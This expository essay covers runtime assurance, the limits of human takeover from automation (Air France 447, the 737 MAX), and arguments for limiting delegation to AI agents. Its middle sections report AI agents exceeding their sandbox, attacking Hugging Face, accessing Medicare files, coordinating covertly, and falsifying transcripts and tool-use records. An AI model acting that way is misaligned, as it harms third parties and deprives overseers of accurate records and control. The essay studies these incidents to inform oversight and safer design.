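Engineers who cannot verify a complicated controller may still be able to verify something simpler that stops it from doing harm. This approach, called runtime assurance, is the strongest reply to the limits of verification. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It combines an unverified controller that does the work, a simple verified fallback controller, and a verified monitor that switches control between them. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a simpler secondary one based on the older 747's.

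Let *S* be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system away from the loss. *S* lies inside the recoverable set and is usually smaller, because it counts only what this one fallback can do. Let *τ* be the time between the monitor's checks plus the time the fallback needs to take over. At each check the monitor applies one rule:

The unverified controller should stay in control only if the system will remain in *S* for the next *τ* seconds, whatever that controller commands and whatever disturbance occurs. Otherwise, the system should switch to the fallback immediately.

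If the system starts in *S*, it is still in *S* at each check. Either it will stay there until the fallback could take over after the next check, or the fallback takes over immediately, from a state it can handle. This holds however the unverified controller works, so that controller can be a neural network, a buggy program or a person.

Take the car from the braking example, with an unverified program driving towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback is an automatic brake. If the car's speed is *v*, its greatest acceleration *a* and its braking deceleration *b*, the monitor can leave the program in charge only while the distance to the obstacle is more than

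vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the brake acts if the program accelerates as hard as it can. The last is the braking distance from the higher speed. At 20 m/s, with *τ* = 0.2 s, *a* = 3 m/s² and *b* = 8 m/s², the monitor has to switch at about 31 m.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions. One is that the model is sound. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², a monitor designed for 8 m/s² will switch too late, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 52 km/h. Another is that the monitor can measure the state. If its sensor overstates the distance by 3 m, the car will hit the obstacle at about 25 km/h even on a dry road. Mars Polar Lander and Three Mile Island both show how a wrong reading can lead to failure even when the rule is correct.

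The fallback has to work when the monitor switches to it, so it gives little protection if it shares a power supply, a sensor or a brake line with the controller it replaces. The system also needs a safe state and enough time to reach it. A car can usually stop at the roadside, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Engineers can allow more time by having the monitor switch earlier, but it will then interrupt the better controller more often when nothing is wrong.

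American F-16 fighters carry a runtime assurance system that takes control at the last moment when it predicts a collision with the ground, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The unverified controller in this case is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness. The US Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots.

A simple, well-tested fallback helps most with the statistical problem, because nobody has to test the complicated controller for 340,000 years. Engineers still have to understand the physics and specify the right loss to prevent. The tear straps on Aloha Airlines Flight 243 were such a fallback, and they failed because the model behind them was wrong.

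### Certifying AI agents

AI agents make every part of verification harder, beginning with deciding what to certify. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a combination of a model, a "harness" (the software that supplies its tools, memory and permissions), the environment in which it acts and the person or institution that gives it authority. Changing the harness can change what the agent does even if the model stays the same, so a certificate for the model alone covers only part of the system. Zhu and Cai reviewed work published up to the end of August 2026 and found stronger evidence for the growing range of actions agents can take than for anyone's ability to verify the results or recover from mistakes. This comparison is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, because they chose representative studies instead of surveying the whole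 field.

Kroll and colleagues make a similar objection to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They consider good scores necessary but treat them as evidence about a component. Their example is a program that selected patients for extra medical care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. American health services spend less on Black patients than on other patients with the same illnesses, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its cost predictions could have passed a check for accuracy. The mistake was using cost as a measure of need, which is a question for validation. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety engineers' methods for assessing whole systems also apply to AI.

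If an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a serious error, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*. A perfect score on 300 tasks is therefore consistent with an error rate of about 1 percent, or about 10,000 serious errors in a million tasks. This bound holds only if the test tasks resemble the real ones and the agent stays the same.

Agents often change after they are tested, and each change makes some of the earlier results out of date. An owner can update an agent, reconfigure it or connect it to a new tool, and it may behave differently when it works with other agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026. The questions it leaves for research include when a single certification is enough, when an agent needs continuous checking, what evidence would justify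 recertifying it and who may suspend its approval.

Runtime assurance looks more promising than certifying the agent itself, as long as the limits are easy to state. Engineers can verify a monitor that stops an agent from opening certain files or spending more than $100 a day, whatever the model outputs. A monitor that stops the agent from sending a customer bad advice is much harder to build. No equation measures how close an email is to causing harm, and once the email is sent, there may be no fallback that can recall it. POLAR tries to block such actions in advance, but nobody has proved that its table of reversals is correct.

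## Whether people can take back control in time

When engineers cannot verify a system or build a reliable monitor for it, they often have a person supervise it. For example, a pilot watches the autopilot, or an employee approves an AI agent's actions, and steps in if something goes wrong. This makes a failure recoverable only if the supervisor can notice it, understand it and act before it becomes irreversible, and automation can make all three harder.

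### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control with some examples from aircraft, explains why operators can struggle to take over from an automatic system. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to automate their work, but they can automate only what they know how to, so operators are left with the rest. Operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, usually when the process is already behaving abnormally. Taking over therefore requires more skill than ordinary operation, but the operators have had less practice.

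An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. Someone who has spent months only watching may have lost this skill, which makes it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge of how the plant works also fades without use. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience.

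To take back control, operators need to know what the plant is doing now. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a machine within seconds has no time to do this.

Watching for faults is difficult too. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the fault is too large to correct.

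Her remedies include letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or training them on simulators. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so she wanted operators to practise solving problems as well as following procedures. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would work. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

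Bainbridge drew on research about operators but did not measure how often takeovers fail. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues returned to her argument in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012), using case studies from three fields to find where the ironies persisted. Airliners are a demanding test of her argument because their pilots train regularly for emergencies.

### Air France 447

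On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later.

The aircraft was still flyable when the autopilot disconnected. The false airspeed readings lasted only about a minute, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed was to hold a set nose angle and engine power. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft had already stalled.

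A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never said aloud that they were in a stall. Later the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers rejected the data behind the warning, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. This made the correct action look like a mistake, much as Bainbridge had feared for an operator out of practice.

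The BEA found that the two co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in flying the aircraft by hand or using the unreliable-airspeed procedure. They had little chance to learn on the job, since the autopilot flies nearly all of a long cruise.

The crew also had less than four minutes in which to take back control. The stall began within about a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, and the BEA thought that after it, only a very determined crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered. Earlier crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had kept control, so a successful takeover was possible, but it required pilots who had just been monitoring the autopilot to respond correctly within the first minute.

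### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in total, on Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail surface, or stabiliser. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and it would act again after the pilots corrected it.

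Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS movement within four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A pilot would therefore have about 1.1 degrees to correct after four seconds and the full 2.5 after ten.

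The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the stabiliser movement without simulating the sensor fault that could cause it. In the accidents, the same fault also made the captain's control column shake as if the aircraft were stalling, and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air pilots had to identify the stabiliser problem among these other problems, and Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. Indonesia's investigators found that the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

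The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, eventually switched off electric power to the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. This was the right remedy, though they did not know about MCAS. They left this step out of their written report, so the next crew had to work out the problem for themselves.

The Ethiopian pilots switched off the power as well. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. They appear to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

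American and French investigators argued that Ethiopia's 2022 final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The pilots had left the engines at take-off power, and flying more slowly would have reduced the force on the wheel. The objection is fair, but it also shows how limited the means of recovery had become. Switching off the power stopped MCAS from making things worse but could not undo what it had already done.

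### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Unlike pilots, who know within seconds that something is wrong, the supervisors of an AI agent may not find out until the harm is complete. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

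OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, lists several earlier occasions when its staff had noticed trouble.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees message-board activity and unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the hacking test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
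| 7 July | The tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert sounds at 12:03 UTC, and responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. By then the agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and cancelling the credentials could not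 undo that.

Detection was late, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes a failure to act on warnings. The alert of 27 June worked, and responders traced it to the right test, but they judged that the test could continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance, even after the repair in early July.

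About 76 hours passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and their first success against Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it made this estimate already knowing what to look for. If the estimate is right, responders could have taken five and a half hours, as they did on 19 July, and still acted before the breach.

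OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This change may matter more than the new monitor, because it lets responders stop a test without first understanding it. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

METR did not examine OpenAI's detection or response, but its findings suggest that a person could have directly supervised little of what the agents did. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Spending ten seconds on each would take one person 194 hours, or eight days without a break. The three outside investigators had to use AI agents for much of their analysis, and those agents were often unreliable.

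METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, and they again raise Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm system is not working.

### The Medicare files

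On 18 June 2026, another OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learned of the access in August, during a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack, and told the government on 10 September.

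Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*, gives enough dates to divide the delay into stages. OpenAI says only that its discovery came in mid-August, so the first two figures are approximate.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the access to its discovery by OpenAI | 58 |
| From the discovery to OpenAI's email | 26 |
| Until the agency, Services Australia, read the email | 1 |
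| Until it told the government's cyber security agency | 4 |
| Until it first asked OpenAI for details | 7 |

OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, so the delay on the Australian side was much shorter than OpenAI's. But the government had also failed to notice the access itself, and its investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

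Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. That is natural, but it made the agency that owned the website wait for a diagnosis it did not need. An earlier warning would have let the agency close the weakness sooner, before anyone else could use it, though it could not have reversed the access.

Searching old records is also expensive. OpenAI told Australia it was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents.

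Detection was faster in at least one later case. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, according to Kwon, OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper contact with the internet. He said this let the company alert the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, although a warning after an intrusion comes too late to prevent it.

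### What people and automatic protection do best

People sometimes recover from failures that no designer prepared for. In July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. The manufacturer had considered losing all three so unlikely that it provided no procedure. The crew, helped by an instructor travelling as a passenger, steered by changing the power of the two remaining engines. The aircraft crash-landed at Sioux City about 44 minutes later, and more than 180 of the 296 people aboard survived.

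No automatic system of the time could have done this, because nobody had thought to program it. But the crew knew at once that they had lost control and could see the effect of each adjustment. They also had 45 minutes to experiment, whereas the pilots of Air France 447 had about a minute before the stall.

Automatic protection, such as the F-16's ground-collision system or the control rods at Three Mile Island, has an advantage over human operators when there is no time to experiment, but only if its designers foresaw the danger.

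*The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) describes a design for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen in which an AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration in 200 seconds. The warning gives operators a chance to contain the leak and avoid a costly emergency shutdown. If the gas still reaches that concentration, the shutdown happens automatically.

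Safety in this design does not depend on the operators alone, so they can respond late. Flehmig and colleagues still warn that a very reliable AI system may make the operators complacent. The design is a case study on paper, so it provides no evidence about how often real crews would use the 200 seconds well.

### Approval and recovery

Many organisations supervise AI agents by having a person approve their actions. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that constant requests lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. This problem, known as approval fatigue, is related to the one Bainbridge described, but it arises from seeing too many similar requests rather than too little activity. Shi and DiFranzo reason from earlier research on automation and did not measure the effect.

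A supervisor could plausibly oversee an agent better by checking only the requests that involve something hard to reverse. Suppose an agent asks for approval 300 times a day and a careful check takes two minutes. Checking everything would take ten hours, so the supervisor glances at each request for five seconds and finishes in 25 minutes. If only ten requests involve something hard to reverse, the supervisor could check those properly in 20 minutes and let the agent do the rest. But somebody has to identify those ten correctly, and the disagreements over labelling agents' tools show that this is difficult.

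The timing of a human check matters as much as the attention people give it. Shi and DiFranzo note that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message records consent too late. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 37 clearly described monitoring records, 6 the placement of checkpoints and 2 recovery. The sample was not representative, and developers may have controls that they do not publish. Still, the documents seldom explained how anyone would stop or repair a mistake.

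A supervisor makes recovery more likely when a clear signal arrives early enough and the supervisor has a practised response that still works. If stopping is safe, a simple response is enough. Pausing a test of AI agents uses some time and computing, so responders can stop at the first serious doubt and investigate afterwards, but pilots can't pause a flight to investigate. If the signal comes after the loss, or the only available response no longer works, the supervisor can approve the action or take the blame for it but can't undo the damage.

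## The argument for limits on delegation

Where neither verification nor a supervisor can prevent a permanent loss, people can still decide not to hand over the task. Delegation means giving a system authority to act without a person approving each action. The case for limiting it has four premises:

1. Verification leaves some probability of serious failure.
2. Nobody can recover from some of these failures.
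3. Further verification makes such failures less likely but does not make them recoverable.
4. For some losses, the remaining risk is unacceptable.

The conclusion is that people should refuse or restrict some delegation, however well engineers have verified the system. Perrow reasoned similarly about nuclear technology. According to the Columbia Journal's review of *Normal Accidents*, he held that nuclear accidents are unavoidable and may be catastrophic, so people should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

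Most of the disagreement is about whether the remaining risk is unacceptable. The words "however well" are justified only if that risk is unacceptable at every level of verification that engineers can reach. The argument also doesn't show that doing a task themselves, or leaving it undone, would be better for people than delegating it, which they need to know before refusing to delegate.

### Small chances and many actions

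Testing and proof cannot rule out failure except in the simplest systems. If a system fails with probability *p* on each action, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of failure per action | 100,000 actions | 1 million actions | 10 million actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% | 63% |
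| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million actions is 63 percent. Making the system ten times more reliable cuts this to about 10 percent. If people then use the system ten times as much, the chance returns to 63 percent.

A person who makes 100 decisions each working day takes about 40 years to make a million, while a thousand copies of an AI agent, each working at the same daily rate, take ten days.

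Greater safety can encourage more use. Perrow's example in *Normal Accidents* is ski resorts, which advertised to novices once the equipment and slopes had become safer. The additional novices caused more accidents, including some in which they ran into experienced skiers. Collins describes a similar case at sea in *Charles Perrow’s Normal Accidents*. Ships that had stopped or crawled in fog began to speed through it once they had radar. This worked while other ships were slow, but as more ships fitted radar and sped up, they collided with each other.

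Neither example includes a count, and the effect is not universal. Airlines carry many times more passengers than they did in the 1970s, yet fewer people die in airliner crashes each year.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but copies of the same program may fail together. Suppose the million actions come from 1,000 copies that all face the same 1,000 different situations, each at the same moment, and all respond in the same way. The chance of any failure drops from 63 percent to 0.1 percent, but a failure now causes 1,000 losses at once. The average number of losses is one in both cases.

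A hospital that loses its computer system can send patients to a neighbouring hospital, unless the neighbour has lost the same system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) raises this concern about essential institutions that rely on shared models. If many identical copies of a model fail at once, people may be unable to recover from a failure that they could easily have recovered from in any one place.

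### Making failures recoverable instead

The most practical objection to the argument is that redesigning a system, unlike verifying it, can change what people are able to do after it fails. If a database keeps deleted records for 30 days, for example, most mistaken deletions are only an inconvenience.

Let *q* be the share of failures from which nobody recovers. The average number of permanent losses in *n* actions is then

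n × p × q

Suppose each action has a one-in-a-million chance of failing (*p*) and every failure is permanent (*q* = 1). If a redesign lets people recover from 999 of every 1,000 failures, the chance of a permanent loss in a million actions drops from 63 percent to 0.1 percent. Without the redesign, engineers would have to make failures a thousand times rarer to get the same result.

Redesign cannot make some losses recoverable, such as a leaked secret or a patient's death. The argument for limits on delegation applies only to tasks where a failure would still be permanent after engineers had done what they reasonably could to make it recoverable, which is fewer tasks than it first seems to cover.

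Some regulators already treat reversibility as a separate feature of a risk. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists whether a harm is "difficult or impossible to reverse" alongside its size, speed and tendency to cascade.

### Whether people would do any better

People also cause permanent losses, so the failures of an automated system count against it only in comparison with theirs. Suppose a person and a system do the same work:

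| | Person | System |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure per action | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of failures never recovered | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of permanent loss per action | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Failures in a billion actions | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Permanent losses in a billion actions | 100 | 100 |

Suppose a system fails one-tenth as often per action as the person it replaces, but its failures are ten times as likely to go unrecovered. Each action is then as likely to cause a permanent loss as before, and if the system takes ten times as many actions, it causes ten times as many permanent losses. Comparing the safety of the two therefore requires knowing what share of failures people recover from in each case, as well as how often each fails.

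Failures of automated systems may be recoverable less often, partly because these systems act quickly and at large scale. Knight Capital's router made about 1,500 trades a second, whereas a clerk making the same mistake by hand would have made only a few before a colleague could step in. CrowdStrike sent one faulty file to millions of computers.

An agent may also carry out an instruction that a person would question. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a type of failure that Microsoft's testers identified, in which a user asks an agent to "get rid of" one record and the agent deletes the whole database table.

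People with similar training can repeat each other's mistakes, as copies of a program can. The operators at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, for example, both cut back the cooling water. But the copies are easier to correct, because one correction can reach all of them, while an organisation has to train each new employee.

A false alarm in June 1980 shows how people can catch a machine's error. American command posts received reports of incoming Soviet missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. *Normal Accidents* traces the reports to a faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents. A routine message for testing the communication lines used the same format as a real warning but listed zero missiles, and the chip changed the zero to a two. Staff at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, knew the alarm was false because neither satellites nor radar had detected a launch. When the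 alarm recurred three days later, they dismissed it in less than three minutes.

If a system had launched missiles in response to the first report, nobody could have called them back. A program could have compared the report with the radar as well as a person did, so the independent sensors mattered more than the human. But NORAD had no monitors showing what its equipment actually sent to the command posts, and its engineers added them only afterwards. The advantage of a person is that people can doubt a message even when nobody has foreseen how it might be wrong.

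Refusing to delegate can also cause permanent losses. Several more F-16 pilots would have died without the aircraft's automatic ground-collision avoidance system. If human drivers cause 100 deaths a year in some city and an automated system would cause 10, refusing the system results in 90 more deaths a year.

This objection defeats any rule that forbids delegation merely because a failure would be permanent. It is much weaker when the system's worst failure would be far larger than any failure of the people it replaces. The 90 lives are a good reason to automate the city's cars, but they would not be a sufficient reason if a single bad update could make every car crash on the same morning.

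### How small a risk is acceptable

The Columbia Journal's review of *Normal Accidents* quotes Philip Handler, a former head of the National Research Council, asking whether a very small probability of a very large catastrophe is more acceptable than the near certainty of a few casualties every year. Suppose one technology kills 10 people every year, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million. Both average 10 deaths a year, so anyone who looks only at the average should be indifferent between them.

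One reason to fear a catastrophe more than the same number of scattered deaths is that a society recovers from it less easily. The *Book Review* from Ohio University compares 50 traffic deaths across a state with 50 deaths in a town of 100 people. Those who lose a relative on the roads still have a community to support them, while the survivors in the town may not.

Who bears the risk also matters. Perrow divides victims into four groups: operators; other staff and users, such as passengers; innocent bystanders; and fetuses and future generations. The later groups are generally larger, receive less compensation and know less about the risk. He also objects to comparing dangers that people choose for pleasure, such as skiing, with those that firms impose on others for profit. A company that lets an agent handle its customers' records imposes a risk of this kind, since the customers usually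 have no say.

The estimate may be wrong. The physicist Richard Feynman found that before the *Challenger* accident, NASA managers put the risk of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers closer to the equipment put it at 1 in 100 or 200. Two of the shuttle program's 135 flights ended with the loss of the shuttle.

Even a small chance that a risk analysis is badly wrong can matter more than its estimate. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 percent chance that it is wrong and the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the estimate.

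However, the argument needs a threshold for acceptable risk that is above zero, because every action has some tiny chance of leading to disaster, and someone who accepted none could not cross a road. The threshold can still be extremely demanding. Suppose people will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of some catastrophe over ten years, and a system will take a billion actions in that time. Each action can then have at most a 1 in 10 trillion chance of causing the catastrophe. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 30 trillion realistic trials without a failure.

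In such a case, "however well verified" means verified as well as anyone can currently manage. If engineers can later show that the risk is low enough, perhaps by making the system simple enough for a convincing proof, this reason for refusing to delegate no longer applies. The argument is strongest for systems that act very often, could cause a very large loss and are too complicated to prove safe.

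### Abandon, restrict or tolerate

Perrow sorted technologies using a second chart. One axis shows the potential for catastrophe, from system accidents and component failures together. The other shows the cost of the alternatives. The *Book Review* from Ohio University lists his three categories:

| Policy | Where it applies | Perrow's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High potential for catastrophe and cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
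| Restrict | Somewhat less dangerous, or with more expensive alternatives | DNA research, some marine transport |
| Tolerate and improve | Low risk, expensive alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, road safety |

The chart adds a comparison missing from the four premises, so two equally dangerous technologies can belong in different categories because one is easier to replace. Perrow admitted that he placed each technology in an "impressionistic" way. He also urged readers, in the closing words of *Normal Accidents*, to redesign some systems "regardless of short-run costs", which fits poorly with a chart that takes costs into account.

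The argument for giving up nuclear power depends on what replaces it. Perrow suggested solar power or safe coal-fired plants, but he left out most of the harm from burning fossil fuels because it comes from normal operation rather than from accidents. Coal smoke kills people every year, and much of the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. A country that replaced its reactors with coal plants would avoid a small chance of one permanent loss but almost certainly suffer others.

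The American record since then has also been better than many experts expected. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated at least a 50 percent chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005, and the United States had none. But Chernobyl and Fukushima were both worse, and Perrow (2011) wrote after Fukushima that such accidents will happen despite the best attempts to prevent them.

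Collins draws a more general lesson from Perrow, that it is better to reduce the damage a failure can do than to keep adding fixes that make the system more complex. Restricting a technology can reduce that damage, so restriction is more than a compromise between abandoning the technology and accepting it. A chemical plant that stores a tenth as much poison may leak just as often, but its worst possible disaster is smaller.

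### The value of waiting

Economists have a separate argument for caution that does not depend on finding a risk unacceptable. According to a reading list from the Maxwell School at Syracuse University, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) concludes that people should develop natural areas more slowly when they are uncertain about the areas' future value. In the same year, Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion about investment and called it the "irreversibility effect".

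Suppose a government can dam a wild valley now or in ten years. The dam would bring a net benefit of $10 million in the first decade and $50 million after that. The wild valley brings nothing in the first decade. After that it is worth either $90 million or nothing, with equal probability, depending on whether a plant that grows there yields a useful drug. Scientists will know the answer by the end of the first decade.

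| Choice | First decade | Afterwards | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $10 million | $50 million | $60 million |
| Never build | 0 | $90 million or 0 | $45 million |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | $90 million or $50 million | $70 million |

A government that compares only building now with never building will build now and end up, on average, $10 million worse off than if it had waited. Waiting is better because it lets the government keep the valley if the plant turns out to be useful and build the dam if it does not.

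The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the dam example, a government that waited ten years but learned nothing would then build the dam and gain $50 million. If it learned more while waiting, it would gain $70 million on average, so the quasi-option value is $20 million. Waiting also loses the $10 million that the dam would have brought in during the first decade, so the net gain from waiting is $10 million.

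Finance has a related concept called "option value", which is the net $10 million in this example. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two concepts are connected.

Waiting is worthwhile only if people may learn something. If the scientists had only a 40 percent chance of finding the answer, waiting would be worth $58 million, and the government should build now. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If the dam would also prevent $15 million of flood damage in the first decade, building now would be worth $75 million and would again be the better choice.

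A hospital that leaves a decision to its doctors this year can still delegate it to an automated system next year, when it knows more about the system. If it delegates now and a patient dies as a result, it cannot reverse the death. This is a reason to delay delegation rather than refuse it permanently, and it gets weaker as evidence comes in. The hospital may also learn little about a system it never uses, so a trial on decisions that doctors can easily correct is often better than waiting.

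Delegation can become hard to reverse if an organisation loses the staff who used to do the work. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not have this effect, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the task, and institutions that can change the arrangement. These cost money to maintain, but they let people take the task back.

### Limits proposed for AI agents

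Recent proposals for AI agents include several kinds of limit, each of which responds mainly to one premise of the argument.

| Limit | Rule | Premise it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Graded authority | The harder an action is to reverse, the less freedom the agent has | Nobody can recover from some failures |
| Abstention | The agent stops when it lacks information or permission | Verification leaves some probability of failure |
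| Cap | The agent cannot exceed a fixed amount | The remaining risk is unacceptable for some losses |
| Delay | The action takes effect only after a waiting period | Nobody can recover from some failures |
| Exclusion | The agent may never take the action | The remaining risk is unacceptable for some losses |

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes graded authority for teams of people and AI systems. Each task has a level of autonomy, which the team can raise or lower according to measured results, and every output has a named human owner. Lowering the level does not reverse anything the agent has already done. The method therefore suits work such as drafting reports, where a team can learn from early mistakes. It is less suitable where the first mistake could be permanent, unless the team sets the starting level by how reversible the action is. Bara has not yet tested the framework in the field.

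*The Interposition Problem*, an essay Stefano Valente posted in 2026 on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, grades actions by whether they are reversible, how large their effects are, whether a person has time to review them, and how closely they express who the user is. For example, an agent could sort a user's email on its own but would need approval before sending a reply that commits the user to a payment.

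Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian favour abstention, in which an agent pauses before an action that is not yet justified. They describe three situations that call for it:

- Information is missing. A user says "give Sarah a bonus" without specifying which Sarah or how much, so the agent asks for those details.
- The agent cannot confirm something the action depends on, such as whether an earlier step worked. It makes one limited check, then hands the matter to a person if the answer is still unclear.
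- The action would create a commitment or have a large effect, and the user has not approved it. The agent explains the consequences and asks for approval.

They argue that common benchmarks discourage agents from pausing. Some tests of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

In a preliminary evaluation with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, software that enforced these pauses blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions. The agents remained usable in 75 to 92 percent of the scenarios where the user had authorised the action. Blocking about 90 percent of hazardous actions is valuable because it reduces failures roughly tenfold, but a tenfold increase in use would cancel out that reduction, just as it would cancel out a tenfold improvement in reliability.

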